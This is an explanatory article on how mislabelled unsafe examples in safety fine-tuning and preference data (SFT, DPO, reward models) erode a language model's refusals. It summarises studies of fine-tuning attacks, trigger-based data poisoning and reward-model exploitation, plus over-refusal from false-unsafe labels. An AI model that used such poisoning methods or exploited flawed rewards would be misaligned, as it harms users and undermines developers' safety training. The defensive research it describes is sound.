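# Mislabelled unsafe examples in fine-tuning data: how they make a language model harmful and how annotation errors arise

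## Safety labels and how training uses them

A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets most of its ability from learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Some of that text is abusive or dangerous, and after this first stage, the model will often write similar text if a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it again on a much smaller set of conversations, so that it answers ordinary questions well and declines to help with harm. Before fine-tuning, people or other models review these conversations and add safety labels, which record whether a reply is acceptable, how harmful it is, or which of two replies is less harmful.

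An unsafe example that a rater marked as safe has a false-safe label, and a safe example marked as unsafe has a false-unsafe label. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that if annotators wrongly mark unsafe conversations as safe, a model fine-tuned on them "may be harmful". Their own experiments trained classifiers, not chatbots, so this is a conjecture, though a natural one. The experiments in the following sections test it.

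### What a safety dataset contains

An entry in a safety dataset usually consists of a prompt, one or more replies, and a label. In a harmless example, a user asks for a text message to send to a brother who has burnt the dinner. Reply A teases him about the smoke alarm, and reply B calls him useless.

For the simplest label, a rater reads a single reply on its own and marks it safe or unsafe. The public dataset in *BeaverTails* (2023) has these labels on 333,963 question-answer pairs, with 44.64% labelled safe and 55.36% unsafe.

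A severity score records how bad a reply is. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project on safety classification for Southeast Asia, uses a scale of five evenly spaced grades from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Reply B might get 0.25, the grade between "safe" and "sensitive". The researchers then use fixed thresholds to convert the scores into three labels, so a small difference in score near a threshold can change the label. Qwen (2025), a Chinese developer of open models, handles the same difficulty with a middle category, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application.

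A rater can also compare replies, for example by reading both messages to the brother and picking A as the less harmful one. This doesn't show whether either reply is safe, because the rater would still pick one if both were vicious. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that the preferred reply in a widely used safety dataset is often harmful. The meaning of a choice also depends on the rater's instructions. When Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons at the AI company Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they asked the raters who were trying to provoke the model to pick the *more* harmful reply. To train a harmless model on those choices, developers must first reverse them.

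*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) combines all of these labels in one dataset. It marks 265,000 question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe and gives the unsafe ones a severity level. Minor harm is short-lived and people recover from it without outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law, and severe harm often affects whole groups and lasts. The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons.

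### From label to training

The most direct use of a safety label is to decide whether a reply enters supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given replies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such pipeline. A model with the company's safety policy in its instructions writes several candidate answers to a request. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade text in place of a human rater, discards answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse benign ones. Another model rewrites the reasoning in the remaining answers to remove recitations of the policy, and the new model trains on the result without being given the policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar filter at OpenAI.

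When the judge passes a harmful answer by mistake, the answer enters the training set, and plain SFT trains the model to imitate it just as it does the good answers. SFT has no way to represent a bad example, so only the correctly labelled examples on similar requests counteract the harmful one.

The damage done by marking an unsafe reply as safe can depend on how the training data is filtered. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) describes training a model to correct harmful replies. One of its datasets has two replies to each prompt, and the filter keeps a prompt only if one reply is marked safe and the other unsafe. The reply marked unsafe becomes the input and the one marked safe becomes the target. If only one reply is unsafe and a rater marks it as safe, the filter drops the prompt and the dataset shrinks slightly. If both replies are unsafe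 and a rater marks one as safe, the model learns from that unsafe reply as an example of a good correction.

Labels also determine which of the two replies in a preference pair is marked "chosen" and which "rejected". Both replies answer the same prompt, and training on the pair makes the model favour the chosen one. Developers use two main methods. One is to train a reward model on the pairs to score replies, then use its scores to guide further training of the chatbot, as Bai and colleagues did. The other is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. *DOG-DPO* (2026), for instance, built pairs directly from the field in PKU-SafeRLHF that records which reply the annotators judged safer.

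If that field is wrong, training favours the harmful reply over the safe one. In one respect this is worse than the same error in SFT, because the model also learns to avoid the safe reply. A reward model trained on the pair learns the error as part of its scoring rule, then applies that rule to new replies that no rater ever saw.

Some developers skip the pairs and use a judge's label directly as the reward. Under Reflection AI's rule, the model passes on a harmful request if it refuses or steers elsewhere and fails if it answers, and the reverse applies to a harmless request. If a harmful request is mislabelled as harmless, the model therefore passes by answering and fails by refusing. Yuan and colleagues use a graded reward, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a detailed harmful reply has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and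 a courteous refusal has 0.4. With correct safety scores of 0 and 1, their rewards are 0 and 0.4. If the judge mistakenly gives the harmful reply a safety score of 1, its reward rises to 0.9. The more helpful the harmful reply, the more this mistake raises its reward.

Finally, developers use labels to train safety classifiers, models that mark text as safe or unsafe. These classifiers filter data and check the prompts and replies of a deployed chatbot. Qwen trained one on more than 1.19 million examples, labelled partly by people and partly by a vote among its own models, and acknowledges that the data contain annotation noise. A false-safe label trains the classifier to mark similar text as safe. This causes harm indirectly, when the classifier lets a chatbot's harmful reply reach a user, or when a developer uses it to label another dataset and it repeats the error across many examples.

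The balance of labels also seems to matter. The Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples, from an even split, made its classifier more permissive and moved some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. False-safe labels would also raise the proportion of examples labelled safe. However, the same report later describes a classifier trained with extra safe examples as its strict one, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

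### Why false-unsafe labels mostly cost helpfulness

Zhu and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which a safe reply is labelled unsafe. A user in BeaverTails asked how to hack Amazon to get free books, the assistant replied that this could not be done legally, and the label was "unsafe". If a developer only uses the labels to filter replies for SFT, the dataset loses one decent answer, but the model learns nothing harmful because it isn't trained on that reply.

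False-unsafe labels do more harm when the developer pairs flagged prompts with refusals, because the model also learns to refuse similar requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues removed the harmful part of harmful training prompts and kept the innocent remainder. A version of the Llama 3 model without its safety training refused 3.63% of these cleaned-up prompts. After SFT on only harmful prompts paired with refusals, it refused all of them. When the researchers gave ordinary helpful examples 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71.37%. The model picked up this habit from correctly labelled prompts, and a false-unsafe label would teach it directly. The result is a chatbot that refuses ordinary programming questions such as "How to kill a python process", the example in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). The user gets no answer, which is annoying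 and sometimes serious, but the model has not helped anyone do harm.

False-unsafe labels can also make a model less safe, in two ways. In a preference pair, wrongly marking the safe reply as the more harmful one promotes the other reply, and if that reply is harmful, the pair has the same effect as a false-safe label. Developers also care about helpfulness and will give up some safety to recover it. During reinforcement learning (training by reward) of the safety model that fed into Beam, Reflection AI saw refusal of harmful requests rise by 8.3% in relative terms while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later training stage recovered most of the lost helpfulness but gave up about half of the safety gain. A dataset full of false-unsafe labels would presumably add to the pressure to loosen the filter.

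### Random and systematic errors

Random label errors occur by chance, as when a rater's attention slips or an LLM judge labels the same text differently on a second run. Systematic errors cluster in a topic, dialect, format or type of harm. For example, raters who do not know a slang term will miss the threats that use it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical model of labelling in which errors can come from the item, the annotator or the circumstances of the work.

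According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), random error mainly makes measurements less reliable and real relationships harder to detect, while systematic error can produce wrong conclusions even in large samples. Something similar should hold for fine-tuning. If raters miss unsafe replies on a topic at random, and not too often, correct labels on that topic will outnumber wrong ones. If they miss nearly all of them, the model is consistently trained to treat unsafe replies on that topic as safe.

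Some evidence suggests that models learn human labelling errors more easily than artificial ones. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that models robust to artificial noise were not as robust to human errors, because human errors correlate with the text and a model can learn the correlation. An experiment that flips labels at random may therefore understate the damage from the same number of human errors.

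Researchers describe label errors with a transition matrix, a table giving the probability that an example of each true class receives each label. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, rows stand for the true class and columns for the observed label. With perfect labels the diagonal would be all ones and everything else zero. (The convention varies: *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) has rows and columns the other way round.)

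Many methods assume that every unsafe conversation has the same chance of being labelled safe, whatever it is about, which statisticians call class-dependent noise. A more general model is instance-dependent noise, in which the chance also depends on the text of each example. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) illustrates instance-dependent noise with medical images, where some cases are harder to diagnose than others. Safety labels plausibly resemble the medical case, since an open threat is easier to spot than a veiled one.

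### An example with 10,000 conversations

Suppose a developer has 10,000 conversations, of which 3,000 are unsafe. Raters miss 10% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flag 5% of the 7,000 safe ones. The percentages in the table form the transition matrix.

| True class | Marked safe | Marked unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 300 (10%) | 2,700 (90%) | 3,000 |
| Safe | 6,650 (95%) | 350 (5%) | 7,000 |
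| All | 6,950 | 3,050 | 10,000 |

The "safe" pool holds 6,950 conversations, of which 300 (4.3%) are unsafe. A developer who uses this pool for SFT trains the model on all 300.

The 4.3% depends on the share of conversations that are unsafe as well as on the raters' accuracy. If 55% of the conversations had been unsafe, close to the share marked unsafe in *BeaverTails*, the same raters would have produced a "safe" pool of 4,825 conversations, of which 550 (11.4%) were unsafe. Datasets built by provoking a model into bad behaviour contain many unsafe replies, so even fairly accurate raters can leave many of them in the "safe" pool.

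The table also doesn't show how the 300 errors are spread across topics. Say 500 of the 3,000 unsafe conversations concern one topic. If the errors are random, raters miss about 50 of these, or 10%. If all 300 errors are on that topic, 60% of its unsafe conversations go into the "safe" pool. The table is the same in both cases, so a developer who checks only the overall error rate cannot tell them apart.

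## Fine-tuning on harmful replies marked as safe

In supervised fine-tuning, a false-safe label does its damage through the same loss that teaches the model everything else. Take a prompt x and a training reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, which makes every token of the reply more probable.

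### One update on a harmful reply

Suppose a user asks for a message that will make their brother cry over the burnt dinner. A safety-trained model would normally begin with "I", as in "I can't help with that". But the training set includes a reply that begins "You are useless", which a rater wrongly marked as safe. Say the model gives "I" a 97% probability of coming first, "You" 1%, and all other tokens a combined 2%.

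The model computes a score for every possible token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The loss pushes the score of the training token up by 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and pushes the score of every other token down by that token's own probability. If the training reply starts with "You", and the model gives "You" a probability of 1% and "I" a probability of 97%, then "You" gets an upward push of 0.99 and "I" a downward push of 0.97. The second token, "are", is an ordinary continuation of "You", so if the model already gives it 80%, its push is only 0.2. The least probable training tokens therefore get the largest push, and in a reply that the model would have refused to write, many of them come at the start.

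If each update moved the scores by exactly the size of the push, the probability of "You" would go from 1% to 6%, then 29%, then 58%. Real training changes the weights rather than the scores directly, so the steps won't match these numbers. The same weights also produce the opening of every other reply, so an update that makes a refusal less likely here can make it less likely for other harmful requests too.

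### Why the first few tokens matter so much

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained open model from Meta, on 100 harmful question-answer pairs and recorded the loss at each position in the reply. The loss and its gradient, which determines how the weights change, were far larger for the first few tokens than for the rest. The share of harmful test requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

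The researchers explain this by arguing that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mostly changes how a reply begins. The chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful test requests. Its predictions on harmful replies differed sharply from those of the base model (the version before safety training) over the first few tokens, and much less after that. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

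Part of the reason is that people who write example refusals almost always refuse from the first word, so the model gets almost no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that both SFT and DPO mainly change the early tokens and leave later ones close to the base model.

The best evidence that the failure is in the reply's opening comes from a modified loss that strongly resists changes to the first five tokens. The 100 harmful examples raised the Llama model's harm rate to 88.9% with ordinary SFT, but to only 4.6% with the modified loss. For a Gemma model from Google, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. A mislabelled reply can therefore make a model harmful just by weakening its habit of refusing, without teaching it anything new about causing harm.

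### The share that matters

In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, 300 of the 6,950 in the "safe" pool (4.3%) were false-safe. Most of the pool consists of ordinary questions about cooking or code, which give the model little guidance on harmful requests, so the error rate among replies to harmful requests matters more. Suppose the pool also holds 570 conversations in which the assistant rightly refuses a harmful request. The model is then trained on 870 replies to harmful requests, and in 300 of them (34%) the assistant complies.

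Errors do more harm when they are concentrated in one topic. If a topic accounts for a sixth of the unsafe conversations and a sixth of the refusals (95), and all 300 errors fall on it, the assistant complies in 300 of the 395 examples on that topic (76%) and in none on other topics.

This toy calculation assumes that all 300 unsafe replies answer harmful requests, though some may be insults in reply to innocent questions. It treats a mildly rude reply and a dangerous one alike. It also counts every example equally, although an example's effect depends on the starting model. A model that already refuses harmful requests learns little from another refusal and a great deal from a harmful reply, so 34% is probably too low for that model. A model with no safety training may change more in response to the refusals. The calculation also ignores the other 6,080 conversations, which can affect safety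 even if they are harmless. Finally, 34% describes the training data, and the trained model's harm rate can be much higher or lower.

### How few harmful examples suffice

A classic study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), found that fine-tuning on 100 or fewer harmful examples largely removed the safety training of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models then complied with harmful requests that were nothing like the ones in the training examples.

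More recent work puts the number lower still for some models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, fine-tuned four open models on between 1 and 30 harmful examples for each of 13 kinds of harm. When they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, a single example of each kind, 13 in all, made three of the four models much less safe. The effect levelled off at about five of each kind. There is no universal threshold, since Google's Gemma 2 resisted every form of SFT they tried, and one of those forms barely harmed any of the models.

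Those training sets contained only harmful examples, unlike any safety dataset. *GradShield* (2026) mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 harmless examples of dialogue summarisation. Fine-tuning raised the harm rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 4% to 98%, and three other models ended between 96% and 99%. In a second experiment with 1,000 examples in total, the harm rate stayed between 95% and 99% as the harmful share varied from 10% to 90%. Nearly all the damage had therefore happened by 10%, but the experiment did not test the smaller shares that label errors can produce, such as the 4.3% in the example above.

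The harm rate depended heavily on the kind of harmful example. The 98% rate came from question-answer pairs in which the assistant gives plainly dangerous help. When the researchers instead used 100 examples from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which are dialogues with people trying to provoke a chatbot, the rate was only 16%.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) varied the amounts of clean and harmful data separately, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that the number of harmful examples mattered more than their share of the data. The harmful examples in that study contained a trigger, a marker in the prompt that switched the bad behaviour on, so the result may not carry over to ordinary label errors. If it does, collecting more data with the same raters won't help by itself. At the same error rates, 100,000 conversations would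 leave 3,000 false-safe replies in the pool, and the extra cooking questions wouldn't offset them, though the extra refusals might.

Most of these experiments use models with fewer than ten billion weights, which are far smaller than the leading chatbots. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models on average learned harmful behaviour from contaminated data faster than smaller ones, though the Gemma 2 family probably showed the reverse. According to *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, became much less accurate and less safe when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. Those errors were wrong answers within particular subjects, so the loss of safety is closer to emergent misalignment, in which training on bad data in a narrow area produces bad behaviour in many areas, than to the effect of harmful replies marked as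 safe.

### Harmless data weakens safety too

To show that harmful examples caused a high harm rate after fine-tuning, a study needs a control, which is the same model fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data does.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) provide this control in *Unforgotten Safety*. They safety-trained Llama 2 7B themselves on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on three ordinary tasks. In some runs, harmful replies from BeaverTails made up 10% of the data. The table gives the harm rates. The runs in its last column also included safety examples, equal in number to 5% of the task data.

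| Ordinary task | No harmful examples | 10% harmful | 10% harmful, plus safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 66.0% | 76.7% | 5.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% | 6.4% |
| Python code | 46.4% | 86.9% | 7.2% |

Fine-tuning on the maths problems alone caused most of the rise in the harm rate. Making 10% of the data harmful added 11 percentage points, bringing the rate to 76.7%, and raising the share to 20% and 30% brought it to 83.3% and 84.8%. Reporting only the 76.7% would have made the harmful replies seem responsible for a rise that came mostly from the maths problems. With the film reviews, the harmful replies caused nearly all of the rise.

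The main comparisons in *GradShield* don't include a fine-tuning run on clean data alone. But when the same 1,000 summaries were mixed with mild harmful examples, the harm rate was only 16%, so the summaries can't explain much of the 98%.

The effect of harmless data varies widely between studies. In the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on similar maths problems raised the harm rate of Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 from 1.5% to only 3.3%, whereas Alssum and colleagues measured 66.0%. Meta's safety training was far more extensive than 10,000 examples, which may explain the difference, but the two teams also used different test requests and judges. Dialogue summaries raised the Meta model's harm rate more than maths did, to 23.4%.

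Harmless data seems to lower safety because its content or format is new to the model, not because of the fine-tuning process itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared fine-tuning on human-written answers with fine-tuning on the model's own answers to the same questions. The model's own answers lowered safety much less.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that fine-tuning makes a model less safe when it moves the model from refusing to complying. Harmful data does this directly, and it raised the average harmfulness of three models' answers to between 4.59 and 4.74 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which the models would have followed anyway, left the average between 1.00 and 1.13. But when the harmless training data included many prompts that the model had at first tended to refuse,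 learning to answer them raised the average to between 2.08 and 2.82, although a classifier flagged none of that data as harmful. A dataset can therefore make a model less safe even if all its safety labels are correct.

The control also has to match in answer format and length of training, because a difference in either could make the mislabelled examples seem more or less harmful than they are. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and measured harm after every pass through the data. Harm generally rose during the first two passes and then fell, and the two largest models ended about where they had started. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the safety classifier marked many of these meaningless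 replies as unsafe.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has perhaps the cleanest design. It uses 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. The control set contains only the correct answers, and each of the other training sets replaces a fixed share of them, from 1% to 100%, with the harmful answers to the same questions. Only the answers change, as happens when a rater approves a bad reply in place of a good one.

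### What safe examples in the same mix do

Correctly labelled refusals have the opposite effect, and a small number can make a large difference. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained models that had no earlier safety training. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer. Larger numbers made them refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous. By that standard, the 570 refusals in the toy example (8% of the pool) would be plenty if the 300 false-safe replies weren't there.

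The evidence conflicts on how well adding safety examples works when the data also contains harmful replies. In the maths run in the last column of the table, Alssum and colleagues used 250 safety examples against 500 harmful ones. The reasoning that gave 34% would put the share of compliance at 67%, yet the harm rate was 5.8%, well below the rate for clean maths data alone. *GradShield* also tested adding safety examples, and the harm rate fell only from 98% to 93% on plainly dangerous examples, but from 16% to zero on the mild red-teaming dialogues. The *GradShield* runs used twice the learning rate, a different starting model and different harmful data, and it is hard to say which of these matters most.

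*DataRx* (2026) likewise found that mixing in randomly chosen safety examples gave highly inconsistent protection. One possible reason is that a refusal the model would have given anyway has a loss near zero, so training on it barely changes the model. A random sample may contain many such examples.

Safe examples also protect less when some feature separates them from the harmful ones. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 harmful replies, adding a trigger only to the prompts that had harmful replies. The model then had a harm rate of 7.6% on requests without the trigger and 90.9% on requests with it.

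Systematic rating errors might have a similar effect to deliberately planted triggers. If raters miss unsafe replies mainly in one dialect, the dialect marks out the bad examples, and adding correctly labelled examples in other dialects could make the problem worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show this most simply with a small image classifier. They put a white patch on 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They trained the classifier on these and on correctly labelled images of other digits. It then mistook those other digits for a 7 in 9.8% of cases when they had a patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without patches, the figure rose to 60.5%.

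They attribute this to the contrast the clean images provide. If every image of a 0 to 4 has both a patch and the label "7", the classifier can learn to associate the label with the digits. When the training data also includes unpatched digits with correct labels, only the patch can explain the difference in labels.

The same thing happened to a lesser degree in a language model. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a task, each with a special instruction that asked for cheating. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced four fifths of the examples with clean answers under a normal instruction, the rate under the special instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal instruction stayed at its original level. The effect depends on a feature that the bad examples share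 and the clean ones lack, and unrelated ordinary data weakened it. Random label errors have no shared feature, so the concern applies to systematic errors.

### An accidental case

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the harmful examples, but Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found some that had been included by accident. They examined the training data of LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Its developers made it by fine-tuning Vicuna, a text chatbot, on data partly generated by other language models. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged 247 entries as unsafe, including explicit sexual material, insults about religions, and prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The true number is probably higher, since the classifier misses some.

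The team removed the 247 entries, retrained the model and compared the versions on 200 unsafe text questions. The table shows how many questions each version failed to refuse.

| Version | Vicuna, before fine-tuning | LLaVA, original data | LLaVA, 247 entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all weights trained | 19 | 53 | 45 |
| 7B, LoRA | 19 | 62 | 43 |
| 13B, all weights trained | 11 | 20 | 13 |
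| 13B, LoRA | 11 | 29 | 21 |

Cleaning the data undid only between a quarter and three quarters of the increase. The rest presumably comes from harmless data and from unsafe entries that the classifier missed. The exact fractions are rough, because the differences are only 7 to 19 questions and the team counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a failure. Still, cleaning helped in all four rows, and with LoRA the unsafe entries seem to account for a good part of the damage.

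### How far inserted examples stand in for rater error

These experiments support Zhu and colleagues' warning about mislabelled conversations. They are much less useful for predicting how harmful a model would become, because the inserted examples differ from rater errors in several ways.

Researchers often insert blatant examples, such as full dangerous instructions, but a competent rater would catch most of those. The ones raters miss are more likely to be veiled or borderline, so the 16% from the mild dialogues in *GradShield* is a more plausible guide than the 98%. I would not rely on it too heavily, though, because inattentive raters can also pass blatant examples.

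Most of these studies also start with a model that already refuses harmful requests and measure how quickly it stops. False-safe labels in a developer's own safety data, by contrast, act earlier, while the model is still learning to refuse and the correct refusals in the data also have a large effect on it. Developers often follow this with preference training, which may repair some of the damage, or add to it if the same raters supplied the labels.

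Most sets of inserted examples cover many kinds of harm, and so do the tests. Rater errors may instead cluster in one area, and the trigger experiments suggest that clustered errors can produce a model that behaves badly in that area but well in general. Such a problem could easily go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of varied test requests.

A more direct test would follow Zong and colleagues but use careful human review instead of the classifier. A developer could have experts recheck the "safe" pool, train one model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, and compare the models topic by topic.

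## Reversed labels in preference training

Suppose again that a user asks for a message that will make their brother cry over the burnt dinner. One reply declines and the other begins "You are useless". A rater marks the insult as "chosen". Training on this pair pushes the model towards the insult and, unlike the same mistake in SFT, also away from the refusal. One such pair rarely matters, because thousands of others are labelled correctly. The damage depends on how many pairs are reversed and whether they concern the same kind of request.

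### The loss for a preference pair

Reward models and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every reply has a hidden score and that raters usually prefer the reply with the higher one. If the safe reply has the score r_S and the harmful reply has r_H, then

P(rater prefers the safe reply) = exp(r_S) / [exp(r_S) + exp(r_H)] = σ(r_S − r_H)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. That probability depends only on the difference between the scores, called the margin. Raters pick the safe reply 50% of the time at a margin of 0, 90% at 2.2, and 95% at 3.

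To train a reward model, a developer minimises this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The formula has no term for safety, so if the label is wrong, the loss falls as the harmful reply's score rises above the safe one's.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO by using the language model's own probabilities as scores. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to reply y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) the probability from a frozen copy made before preference training. A reply's score is β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to the frozen copy. Putting these scores into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

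loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

This loss can fall even when both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops more. A flipped pair can therefore make a refusal less likely without making that insult more likely. The probability taken from both replies goes to other replies, which may or may not be harmful.

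In DPO, every margin also starts at zero because the scores are relative to the frozen copy. Unlike in SFT, a correct pair and a flipped pair therefore start with equal influence, however well the model already refuses. Kumar and colleagues found that it is common for both replies in a pair to be harmful, and in those cases even a correct label promotes a harmful reply.

### Random flips and clustered flips

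Let p be the probability that a careful rater would prefer the safe reply, and e the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of that rater's preference. The dataset can show the safe reply as "chosen" in two ways. Either the rater prefers it and the label is right, with probability p(1 − e), or the rater prefers the harmful reply and the label is flipped, with probability (1 − p)e. The observed preference for the safe reply is the sum:

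q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

The table gives q when p = 0.9 and the margin that a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model would learn, log [q / (1 − q)].

| Labels flipped (e) | Observed preference for the safe reply (q) | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.34 | −0.66 |
| 100% | 0.10 | −2.20 |

With 20% of labels flipped, the margin halves but still favours the safe reply. Above 50%, it favours the harmful one.

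Few datasets have an overall flip rate near 50%, but a single category of harm might. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs in ten equal categories, and 700 of its labels are flipped. If the flips are spread evenly, they affect 7% of each category, and the observed preference for the safe reply falls from 0.90 to 0.84 in all ten. If all 700 are in one category, 70% of its labels are flipped and the preference there falls to 0.34, while the other nine categories stay at 0.90.

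The derivation assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. If raters who miss veiled threats err only towards the harmful reply, the observed preference is p(1 − e), which is 0.72 rather than 0.74 at a 20% error rate. The derivation also simplifies by using a single value of e for all comparisons, whereas Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat flips as instance-dependent noise.

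Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the two kinds of flip in simulations where they knew the true preferences. A simple model had to learn which features make a reply better, and they measured its angular error, the angle between the direction it learned and the true one. The error was about 0.15 with correct labels. Plain DPO's average error was 0.38 when they flipped between 10% and 40% of labels at random, and 0.59 when they tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The random flips also made the learned preferences too weak, as the formula predicts. Correcting for the flip rate fixed much of this weakness but didn't change the angular error.

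### Why a flipped pair pulls so hard

Rafailov and colleagues also worked out how each pair changes the model during DPO. An update pushes up the log-probability of the chosen reply and pushes down that of the rejected one, and it multiplies both pushes by the same weight:

weight = σ(score of rejected reply − score of chosen reply)

Each pair's weight in training is the probability, by the model's current scores, that a rater would have made the opposite choice. A pair that the model already ranks as labelled gets little weight, and a pair that contradicts the model's ranking gets a lot. This is sensible for correct labels because it concentrates training on pairs the model still gets wrong, but it also gives a lot of weight to a reversed label when the model ranks the pair correctly. Removing the weight isn't an easy fix, because Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output can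 then degenerate.

Suppose the model already favours the safe reply by a margin of 3. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of σ(−3), or 0.05, while a flipped pair has a weight of σ(3), or 0.95. The flipped pair therefore pushes the model towards the unsafe reply about 20 times as strongly as the correct pair pushes it towards the safe one.

The two weights add up to 1 at any margin. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives an exact formula for how much one flipped label shifts the gradient in a simplified class of models. In these models the shift is the same throughout training, but in a real neural network it generally varies with the current parameters.

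The imbalance grows during training. If 5% of pairs are flipped, they supply 5% of the total pull at the start, when every pair has a weight of 0.5, and about half by the time the model reaches a margin of 3 on all pairs. The opposing pulls then roughly cancel and the margin stops growing. This matches the Bradley-Terry result, since a margin of 3 corresponds to a 95% preference.

That argument assumes that similar pairs all have the same margin. In practice most pairs have one label each, and a large model can memorise some of the flipped ones individually instead of learning a compromise. How far memorised labels, whether flipped or correct, affect its answers to new requests is an empirical question. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes using DPO to teach a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one run the training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model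 refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The loss measured the model's preference between two fixed replies, but its own answers depended on which word it produced first. A flipped pair could likewise get a large weight and end up with a low loss without changing anything a user would see.

### Reinforcement learning with a faulty reward model

DPO compares only the replies in the dataset. With a separate reward model, the chatbot writes new replies during reinforcement learning, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward model wrongly gives some kind of harmful reply a high score, repeated rounds of this process will tend to find such replies and make them more common.

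Developers restrain the search with a penalty on how far the chatbot moves from its starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, and Rafailov and colleagues give the solution:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp[r(x, y) / β]

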